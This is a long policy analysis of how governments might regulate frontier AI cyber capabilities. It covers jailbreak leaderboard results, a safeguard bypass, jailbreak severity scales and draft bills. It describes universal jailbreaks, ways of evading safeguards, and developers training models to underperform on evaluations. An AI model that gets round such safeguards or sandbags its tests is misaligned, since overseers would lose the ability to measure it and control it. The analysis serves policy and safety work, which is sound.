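There is still little evidence on whether safeguards hold under sustained pressure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under such pressure, according to a tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched in December 2026. The article gives no figures for this and does not say whether cybersecurity safeguards weaken too.

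CAISI's praise for the safeguards does not show how reliable they are. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic reported only that CAISI praised the old and new safeguards in general terms, and gave no scores.

### What outside testers found

The best public comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. FAR.AI tested four leading models in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had installed its new classifier. It assembled 1,500 attacks from publicly known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. The harmful requests covered cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in one of these fields.

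| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |

The totals and the $14,200 minimum come from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost.

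Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answers after the handover. This is reassuring because the handover would be a weak point if users could trigger it on purpose and then easily jailbreak that model.

FAR.AI's test has large gaps, however. It used only fixed attacks, not the often stronger ones that adapt to a model's responses. GPT-5.5 passed, but CNAS reports that in April, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a clean result. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence that a safeguard is weak, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the safeguard holds. Timm and colleagues call their standard a minimum for the same reason.

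The automated grader also missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that humans judged successful overall, and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. At the cybersecurity rate, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would score about 71% and fall short of the threshold. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, or whether they helped an attacker more than other available tools would.

The test also did not cover anything like Amazon's bypass. A technique that unlocked one kind of defensive work would almost certainly have fallen below the 75% threshold. If Commerce had used this test in June, Fable 5 might have passed it on the day of the order.

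Regulators would have trouble filling these gaps from company documents. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results in the system card, partly because those results depend on Anthropic's internal testing tools. The reviewers found similar practices at other companies. They also criticised a background safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. An outside tester who gets a poor answer might not know whether the model lacks the ability or a hidden safeguard has held it back.

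### What the safeguards cost defenders

Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, doubts that anyone can block this behaviour without harming the people who repair software. Anthropic conceded that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Luta Security says defence consists mostly of this routine work. Moussouris also pointed out that Anthropic had rejected an earlier classifier prototype as impractical because it refused too many harmless queries and used too much computing power.

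Even an accurate classifier can raise many false alarms, because most users are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests come from attackers, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 2% of the rest. It blocks 99 hostile requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic has not published the real ones for the new classifier. The launch figure, under 5% of sessions, covered all users, most of whom were presumably not working on security, so the rate for security teams was probably much higher.

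Resilient Cyber describes a request to Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, made for a piece on the subject. The request triggered a classifier, and Opus 4.8 took over.

A false alarm does less harm when it leads to a handover than when it leads to a refusal. If Opus 4.8 can do the task, a defender loses some quality and perhaps some time. In Anthropic's own replication, Opus 4.8 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. But the weaker model may miss flaws in the hardest code, where Fable 5's extra ability would help most.

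Anthropic also loosens the safeguards for people it has verified. In October it combined Project Glasswing with an existing verification scheme and set up three levels of access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access, for testing power grids and similar systems, requires a review conducted with the US government.

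Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, under three of these settings. It made five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations.

| Access | Runs with a block | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model evidently could complete most of these operations, and the safeguards stopped it from doing so. The results don't measure false alarms, because the tasks were attacks, which Defense Access is supposed to restrict. Anthropic also didn't try to jailbreak the model in this test, so the results show only how well the safeguards handle plain requests, not determined attackers.

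Verification partly addresses Moussouris's objection. Small security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to reply within a few days. Many of them had no realistic way to get Mythos in June. But individual researchers can't get Red Team Access, even though they often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit. Attackers can also try to pass verification by lying about who they are, much as the Chinese hackers posed as a security company in 2025.

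Fable 5's biology safeguards suggest that a wide safety margin does not have to be permanent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that let the classifier trigger on many fewer harmless requests than at launch. A similar improvement may be harder in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders often want the same list of flaws.

A regulator who counts only blocked attacks would miss the repairs that a safeguard delays. AI's benefit to defenders is large. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July.

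### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Along with its list of blocked uses, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

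An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks on which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

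Assessors score capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level. Assessors can't lower that level, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak has produced a new critical flaw in widely used software. The draft is unclear on whether they can also raise the level of a jailbreak with zero capability gain.

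Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that was made public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been high. If a jailbreak led a model to the same flaw today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects it.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a possible successor to the scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari, in *Explained*. The framework also uses four axes, each scored from 0 to 3, and treats capability gain as the most important. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* found the framework and the scale strikingly similar but could not confirm that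 Anthropic had helped to write the framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

The Forum does not regard a jailbreak that scores zero as harmless, and expects developers to handle it through their ordinary policies and existing security ratings. That would have been a sensible way to treat Amazon's finding if it really gave attackers nothing new.

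### Scoring the June bypass

If assessors had used Anthropic's draft in June, the result would have depended almost entirely on the first axis.

| Axis | Likely score for the June bypass |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero for the results in Amazon's report, if Anthropic's replication is right; unknown for harder code |
| Breadth | Above zero, because the technique worked on more than one flaw |
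| Ease of weaponisation | Probably low, because the researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Zero while trusted parties kept the technique confidential, and higher once the press had described it |

On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass is level 0 and the other three rows don't count. This scoring rule restates the argument the company made in June. A regulator who used the scale to judge safeguards would again have to compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5.

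The comparison is worth including because, without it, a developer would have to treat a jailbreak that produces textbook material as seriously as one that produces an unknown flaw in a banking system. But the comparison measures the harm from a bypass, and the CJS scale has no separate score for whether the safeguard worked.

The gap would matter less if assessors scored a technique by the most it can obtain. Anthropic's draft refers to the capabilities that a jailbreak "unblocks", which could mean either the results in a report or everything the technique can obtain. To score the June bypass in the second sense, assessors would need the missing comparison of Fable 5 with other models on difficult code. If Fable 5 found flaws that no widely available model could find, the capability gain would be above zero and the other axes would matter too.

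On the Forum's scale, the top score for capability gain is three, which means that the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model with no safeguards. For Fable 5, that model would be Mythos 5. The bottom score, zero, means that the jailbreak gives no improvement over other models and tools. If an open-weight model one day matches Mythos 5, a jailbreak that removed every safeguard from Fable 5 would seem to fit both definitions. The Forum would presumably score it zero, since the attacker could do as well with the open-weight model.

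### Who should set the baseline?

Both scales depend on a list of what attackers can already do, and that list changes quickly. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but they also cite a separate CAISI assessment of the model's cyber capabilities.

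GLM-5.3 raises the baseline of what anyone can do without Fable 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that gave attackers something new in June might no longer have done so by October, even if Fable 5 hadn't changed.

Rivals with weak safeguards also raise the baseline of what attackers can already do with existing tools. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost about $58 to find. If the baseline includes whatever a jailbroken Grok can do, one company's neglect lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks at every other company. Tom's Hardware's account suggests that the Forum would count models with fewer safeguards as existing tools. This is realistic, because attackers can use whichever model is easiest to break. But a regulator who relied on the rating would have less and less reason to make any single company improve, even if it could require all of them to. The regulator could avoid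 this by comparing each jailbreak with what attackers could still get if every company under its authority had good safeguards.

The companies that drafted the scales also have an interest in the baseline, since each would benefit from a generous list of existing tools when someone jailbreaks its own model. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores and favors a body with more varied membership. It suggests OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security standards and is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Moving the scales there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it, because the scoring project's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as from the NSA and other government bodies. The article's author is also a founding member.

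CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and rate their severity. Its four axes for severity are universality, depth, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely the technique could spread. A jailbreak that unlocks capabilities people can already get would rate low on the third axis, but it could still get a serious rating on the others if it is broad and easily copied.

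Government testers also have a conflict of interest. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June order, and a developer might doubt that the agency would contradict the Commerce Secretary. A published baseline would help with both this conflict and the companies' own. It would list the reference models, the test tasks and the number of attempts allowed, and include a date so that everyone could tell when it was outdated. Anthropic or Amazon could then dispute a score by rerunning the tests.

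Experience with older security ratings suggests that officials should use the result with some caution. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which inspired Anthropic's draft, rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US agencies used these scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws, although a score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency has since replaced that policy with one that accounts for such circumstances. A jailbreak score has the same limitation. The same bypass, with the same score, may be trivial in a customer service chatbot but serious in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

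## How would a rule be drafted under each reading?

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick did not define the danger, give evidence of it or tell Anthropic how to end the restriction. Two of the four House members who questioned him about these omissions, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, later sponsored a bill that would require the Commerce Secretary to do all three.

A complete rule has to specify what it controls, what triggers it, which other models count for comparison (and on what date), what evidence officials need, who does the testing, how long the developer has to repair a fault, what remedy applies, and how the model can return to release. The answers depend on whether officials want to withhold a capability, prevent added risk, or make safeguards work.

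Several texts already reflect some of these choices. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up voluntary government testing of the most capable models. The main bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July. LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In October, Politico published a competing bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their risks, and regulators gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

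### Object, trigger and baseline

A capability rule would cover the underlying model, so it would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same model and would still apply if the developer added a new classifier. A safeguard rule would have to cover a model together with its classifiers, its monitoring and the people allowed to use it. The FRONTIER Act would permit this, because the Commerce Secretary could limit a restriction to particular users, purposes or means of access, and could make it depend on whether the developer has "specified safeguards or security measures".

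The executive order uses a capability trigger. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on tests of their cyber abilities. The criteria don't include safeguards or rival models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a different trigger for government action: a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account".

Some drafters use training computation to decide which models a rule covers. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the old control on model weights, ECCN 4E091. Like that control, it would miss efficient but dangerous models. Officials could raise the Act's threshold by regulation but not lower it. In its framework, Anthropic starts at 10^25 operations for companies above a certain size and suggests adding a capability threshold later. David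 Sacks objected that a low threshold could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

The baseline in the FRONTIER Act comes close to ruling out Anthropic's June argument. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". It excludes information that people can get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". GPT-5.5 is a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so a developer could defend itself by pointing to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's model.

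The exclusion concerns information, so a developer might argue that a rival model makes the same *assistance* publicly available. A court would probably reject this argument, because the words about foundation models would otherwise have very little effect. The exclusion also ignores the important difference between open-weight and closed rivals. Both are foundation models, so a developer could not point to an open-weight rival even after the capability had spread too widely to be recalled.

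EU law uses comparisons with rival models in almost the opposite way from what Anthropic wanted. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a model that has them falls under the strictest duties. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Proof that GPT-5.5 equals Fable 5 would therefore be a reason to regulate GPT-5.5 too, rather than to exempt Fable 5.

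If a rule takes rival models into account, it must specify when the comparison is made. A baseline fixed on release day keeps a model under control even after its rivals have caught up. A moving baseline, like the one in ECCN 4E091, lets the control end automatically, but someone has to keep measuring the rival models. Because open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a yearly comparison would usually be out of date.

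### Evidence and testers

Officials can test a model's underlying ability only with its safeguards off. CAISI can already do this. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. For a safeguard rule, testers need the version the public uses, with its classifiers running. In June Anthropic promised the government early access to its models and their safeguards.

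The number of attempts matters as much as access. Suppose a rule applies to any model that completes a simulated attack at least half the time. If testers make ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% will meet that threshold more than a third of the time. With 100 attempts, it will meet it about 3% of the time. A rule based on added risk needs even more attempts, because testers have to measure the substitute as well. If the model under review and the substitute both have a true success rate of 30%, and each gets 100 attempts, the model under review still has about a 7% chance of appearing at least ten percentage points better.

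Published tests would let developers and outsiders check such results, but the administration has chosen to keep its testing secret. The executive order calls for a classified testing process. In August officials showed companies a framework for applying it, and Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that they had no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public still did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or which trusted partners get early access. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

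There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to fail them and attackers might learn from them. Hiding the pass mark and the consequences of crossing it is harder to justify, because a developer that knows neither cannot tell whether its next model needs permission.

The two bills rely on private evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license them, and an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's October draft has the same deadline but would only require evaluators to register with Commerce, and would let the companies they evaluate pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic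 Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, expects that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Licensing needs a competent office, though, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises that bill for doing little to establish one.

### Repair, remedy and return

A developer cannot repair a capability without making the model worse. Under a capability rule, the control can reasonably end when rivals catch up, when the government trusts the particular users, or when defenders are ready. To prepare defenders, the executive order sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle (Mayer Brown, 2026).

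A safeguard can be repaired, so the drafter has to decide what happens until the repair is done. A sensible rule would separate containing the fault from repairing it, since the new classifier in June took more than two weeks. Anthropic might have been able to send every request of the affected kind to Opus 4.8 within a day. But those requests looked like ordinary code repair, so a quick block might have caught a large share of Fable 5's programming work.

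Shortly after the June order, Just Security urged Commerce to publish the steps that would remove the threat. The FRONTIER Act would require each emergency order to state the criteria for ending it and describe any corrective action that could remove the threat. The Secretary would have to withdraw the order once the developer met the criteria.

### Three model clauses

The following clauses are illustrations, with invented thresholds. A capability threshold might read:

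> A developer must obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to a model that, with its safeguards off, completes at least 50 of 100 attempts at the reference network attack. CAISI runs the test. The abilities of other models do not affect the result. Commerce reviews the threshold every six months, and the requirement ends for any model that scores below the revised threshold.

An incremental-risk threshold needs a definition of a substitute:

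> A developer must obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to a model if testers succeed on the reference tasks at least ten percentage points more often with that model than with the best substitute. The testers use every unrepaired bypass they know of. A substitute is any model or tool that the public can obtain on the test date and that the United States cannot withdraw. CAISI repeats the comparison every 90 days, and the requirement ends when the difference falls below ten points.

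This version measures what an attacker can reach, so a developer can end the requirement either by repairing the safeguard or by waiting for substitutes to improve. If testers switched the safeguards off, the clause would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, and repairs would not affect the requirement.

A safeguard performance standard has to begin by identifying the models that need safeguards. Without that step, a company could comply by having no barrier to break. It therefore borrows the capability test:

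> The developer of any model that meets the reference capability test must maintain safeguards against prohibited cyber use. A safeguard fails if, within 200 hours, testers find a technique that works on three quarters of the prohibited requests or produces a working exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software. Within 24 hours of notice, the developer must block the affected kind of request for every user or suspend the model. The restriction ends when CAISI makes 300 varied attempts with the technique and none succeeds.

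### The same three cases under each clause

The table shows how these clauses apply to the June bypass, a universal jailbreak of a hosted model far ahead of its rivals, and the release of an open-weight model as capable as the best hosted ones.

| Case | Capability threshold | Incremental-risk threshold | Safeguard standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| June bypass | Licence probably needed from launch, whatever Amazon found | No licence on the published results; unknown for harder code | Probably no failure, unless the technique finds unknown flaws |
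| Universal jailbreak of a leading model | Licence already needed, but Americans keep access | Licence needed until repair, but Americans keep access | Developer must block the requests or suspend the model for everyone |
| Equally capable open-weight release | American developer needs permission; foreign developer unaffected | Same, if the model beats what people can already download | American developer almost certainly cannot comply; foreign developer may ignore it |

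In the June case, the capability clause controls too much. The newer version of Mythos Preview had scored above 50% on the British network attack, so its successor would probably have crossed the threshold on 9 June. Foreign defenders would have lost access to Fable 5 before anyone had reported a fault, and Anthropic's new classifier would not have restored it. GPT-5.5 had scored below the threshold, so the clause would probably not have covered it.

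The other two clauses might have controlled too little in June, and both depend on the missing test of Amazon's technique on difficult code. The UK AI Security Institute had also developed a jailbreak before the launch. If that jailbreak still worked on 9 June and gave access to most of the model's ability, the incremental-risk clause would have required a licence from the first day.

If someone found a universal jailbreak for a model far ahead of its rivals, the capability and incremental-risk clauses would require a licence only for foreigners, even though the jailbreak would work equally well for an American criminal. The safeguard clause handles this case best because it applies to every user, although suspension could disrupt hospitals or utilities that had come to depend on the model.

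The open-weight release defeats all three clauses in some way. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so the safeguard clause becomes a ban on publishing any model above the threshold, but a Chinese developer could still publish one. Under the incremental-risk clause, that model would immediately count as a substitute, and equally capable American hosted models would no longer need a licence. Dropping the licence requirement makes sense if officials only care about denying access, but it removes the pressure to maintain safeguards on the models that amateurs find easiest to use.

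The White House framework avoids this case for now by exempting open-weight models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August that officials were considering whether to include them.

### How people could game the clauses

A developer facing the capability clause could train its model to do badly on the reference attack, or move some of the ability into a separate program that directs the model. Testers can respond by changing the tasks and testing the whole system. Officials can also game the clause. A 50% threshold falls between the published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a hostile official could choose it to restrict Anthropic and spare OpenAI.

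Under the incremental-risk clause, a company could help its model avoid a control by making the substitute stronger or making it look stronger in tests. It could publish the weights of its own older model to raise the baseline for its new one. It could also give testers better tools for running the rival model than for running its own. An official who wanted a control could make the substitute look weaker by testing the rival without tools or by using results from months earlier.

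Anthropic could most easily satisfy the safeguard clause by blocking nearly everything related to security. It would lose some customers, but most of the harm would fall on people who repair software. A drafter could limit how often legitimate requests are blocked, for example by requiring that verified defenders complete at least 90% of a set of legitimate tasks. The clause also gives competitors a reason to look for jailbreaks and report them when it would hurt Anthropic most, so CAISI would need to reproduce a reported jailbreak before giving notice of failure.

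### Forms available under export law

Commerce could put a capability threshold on a temporary control list known as the 0Y521 series (0D521 for software, 0E521 for technology). It uses the series to control items that the existing list does not cover, either because they could give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. A listing normally lasts a year but can be extended while the United States asks other countries to adopt the same control. Exporters need a licence for every destination except Canada.

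In January 2020, BIS used the series to list certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial imagery. Mayer Brown suggests the same method for frontier models, once the government has identified the technical parameters that concern it. Every developer could then read the threshold, unlike the one behind Lutnick's private letter. But a listing describes an item, so it fits a capability rule much better than a rule about whether a classifier currently works.

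The rule could also be drafted as an end-use control, such as the rule on foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June. Safeguards matter under such a rule if they affect the risk of diversion. Commerce could presume an unacceptable risk when a developer offers a powerful model without effective identity checks and monitoring, and drop the presumption when the developer adds them. This would bring part of the safeguard reading into existing law, but it would not cover a harmful user with no known link to a foreign military.

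Licence conditions are more flexible. Commerce could approve named users and require the developer to monitor them, report serious jailbreaks and submit each new classifier for testing. Lutnick's letter of 26 June similarly exempted named institutions. The conditions could differ for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since a licence can authorise one configuration and not the other. But each developer negotiates its conditions in private, and small organisations are unlikely to appear on a list of trusted users.

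Under any of these forms, giving someone access to a hosted model may not be an export. A better-written 0Y521 entry could make the model a controlled item and still not make a customer's query a transfer of it.

### A defect that Americans can also exploit

Export law distinguishes foreign persons from Americans, but a jailbreak works the same way for both. If Anthropic had had a reliable passport check in June, it could have kept serving Americans with the faulty safeguard still in place. The order would then have operated more lawfully, but it would have been less useful as a product recall.

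Treating foreign and domestic users differently is not entirely arbitrary. American prosecutors can charge a hacker in Ohio much more easily than an officer of a foreign intelligence service, and the executive order of 2 June directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Restricting foreigners could therefore target the users whom criminal law deters least. This is a reason to withhold a capability from foreign adversaries, but a weak one for leaving a known fault open to everyone in the United States, including foreign agents who register as Americans.

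Export law contains one rule under which a protective measure decides whether an export has happened. Under section 734.18 of the EAR, which Commerce adopted in 2016, sending unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end. The material must stay unreadable from the sender to the intended recipient, and nobody in between may have the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be at least as effective, and the sender may not deliberately store the material in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo.

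This rule applies whether or not similar technology is available elsewhere. A company can send a secret chip design through a foreign server because the protection works, even if no one else has such a design. Commerce could write a comparable provision for AI, under which giving a foreign person access to a hosted model is not an export if the model's safeguards meet a published standard. The developer would know before release what it had to do, and a serious failure would bring the licence requirement back.

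The analogy with encryption is limited because someone who intercepts encrypted files gets nothing usable, whereas a customer of Fable 5 is supposed to receive answers, and the safeguards have to separate the harmful ones from the rest. Laboratories can also certify encryption against a settled standard, but no such standard exists for resistance to jailbreaks. And accepting such an exception would mean conceding that access to an unprotected model *is* an export, which Anthropic's lawyers would be reluctant to do.

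Under a neighbouring provision, section 734.19, anyone who needs permission to transfer a technology also needs permission to hand over a password or decryption key that they know will release the technology. By the same logic, sharing a jailbreak with a foreign colleague could require a licence. Security researchers would then face much the same trouble they had with the 2013 controls on intrusion software.

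### A statute outside export law

Congress could avoid the distinction between foreigners and Americans by regulating the developer directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model for all users after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A violation could cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

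The June bypass would probably not have met that test. To issue an order, the Secretary would have needed evidence that Amazon's technique could lead to something far worse than what the researchers had obtained. The universal jailbreak of a leading model would meet the test much more easily. For an open-weight model, the Secretary would have to act before an American developer published it.

The bill provides more procedure than the June order did, but it would not necessarily have produced a quicker independent decision. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing before Commerce, which would then have up to 30 days to decide. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the order until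 Commerce had made it final, so an eighteen-day dispute could easily end before any judge considered it.

The sponsors also wanted to prevent officials from using other laws for the same purpose. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the emergency power as the only way any federal official can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Commerce Secretary who preferred export law might still cite a different danger, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence. The developer would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

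Anthropic's October draft uses the same harm threshold, with a shorter list of dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. The draft turns the mixed reading of the June order into a general rule. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the aim was to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

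Critics thought the draft would make the power nearly unusable. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that officials would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. He added that the judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but not how leaving the model available would harm the public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might be weaker because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a strong shutdown power.

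After June, Anthropic had obvious reason for that fear. thezvi answers that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government must be able to take a model down before arguing the case. The two concerns are easier to reconcile for hosted models than for open ones. A short suspension that lapses unless a judge approves it within a week or so would stop an urgent danger and limit the damage from a bad order. Neither bill does quite this, since judicial review comes before the suspension in Anthropic's bill and long after it in the FRONTIER Act.

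Cimino accepted some of the criticism, saying that it was probably time to revisit the harm threshold and that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls. Anthropic's bill would therefore have left Commerce free to send another letter like the one of 12 June.

Two other proposals could still change the outcome. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action and would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). No developer can keep that ability over weights it has published. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a safety bill that sources described as the only viable option before 2027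 (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). By late October, disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (*US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, 2026).

The executive order includes a sentence disclaiming any mandatory licence for AI models. That sentence applies only to the order's section on frontier models, so it did not prevent Commerce from imposing a licence requirement under ECRA ten days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the testing programme is voluntary in name only. The June order supports that argument, since a developer that refuses to cooperate now knows what Commerce may do.

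EU law comes closest to imposing a continuing duty to maintain safeguards. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against adversarial attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under an accompanying voluntary code of practice, safeguards should withstand jailbreaking. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict or recall a model. These duties apply whatever the user's nationality, and open-weight models with high-impact capabilities are not exempt. But the law doesn't specify how effective safeguards must be, so the Commission would have to decide whether a narrow bypass like the one in June showed that Anthropic had done too little.

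### Developers' own clauses on rivals' releases

Some developers had written a form of the availability argument into their safety policies before the June order. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

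Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. If a competitor passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections, because its model would then add little risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

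These clauses follow the incremental-risk test. They make sense for a company that cannot control its competitors, but less sense for a government that can require those competitors to improve.

Two provisions in Anthropic's June 2026 framework favor the opposite approach. Regulators would have to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, so evidence that GPT-5.5 matched Fable 5 would oblige them to examine both companies' safeguards. A developer would also have to publish a new safety report if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability.
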